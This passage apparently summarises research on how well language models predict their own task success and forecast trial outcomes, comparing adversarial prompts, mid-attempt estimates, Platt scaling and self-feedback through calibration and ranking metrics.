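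The adversarial reviewers also took more steps (23.4 on average, compared with 12.7) and cost more than twice as much, so some of the improvement may come from the extra checking rather than the prompt's wording. Even with the prompt, the estimates were poor. Predicting GPT's overall success rate of 35% for every task would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, better than the adversarial reviewer's 0.31. The same is true for Gemini (0.17 compared with 0.51) and Claude (0.20 compared with 0.26).

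A model's calibration can improve while its estimates get worse at ranking the tasks it solves above those it fails. Kaddour and colleagues saw this happen without a harsh prompt when they also asked for estimates while the models' attempts were still in progress. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. Its ECE improved from 31 to 21 points, but its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, almost chance. Claude solved 27% of the tasks, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

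Conversely, more optimistic estimates sometimes had a better ranking. When the researchers combined the estimates from before and after each attempt by keeping the higher one, GPT's AUROC was 0.68 and its ECE was 44 points. Keeping the lower one improved calibration, with an ECE of 32 points, but worsened the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.57.

### When estimates are already too low

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% of the trials were, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5. A prompt that lowered all the forecasts would have moved these averages further from the actual completion rate.

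DeepSeek's forecasts were instead too extreme. The model answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 it would have got by always giving the base rate. Platt scaling, which can pull extreme forecasts towards the middle from both ends, improved the score to 0.148. A prompt that only made the model more pessimistic would have left the zeros unchanged.

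A prompt can also use a model's past results. *REHEARSE* (2025) has a model answer questions in a game that scores its confidence, then adds what it learned about its own bias to the prompt for new questions. This reduced ECE and improved AUROC by up to 0.133, without retraining the model. Unlike an instruction to be harsh, this feedback can lead an overconfident model to lower its estimates and an underconfident one to raise them.
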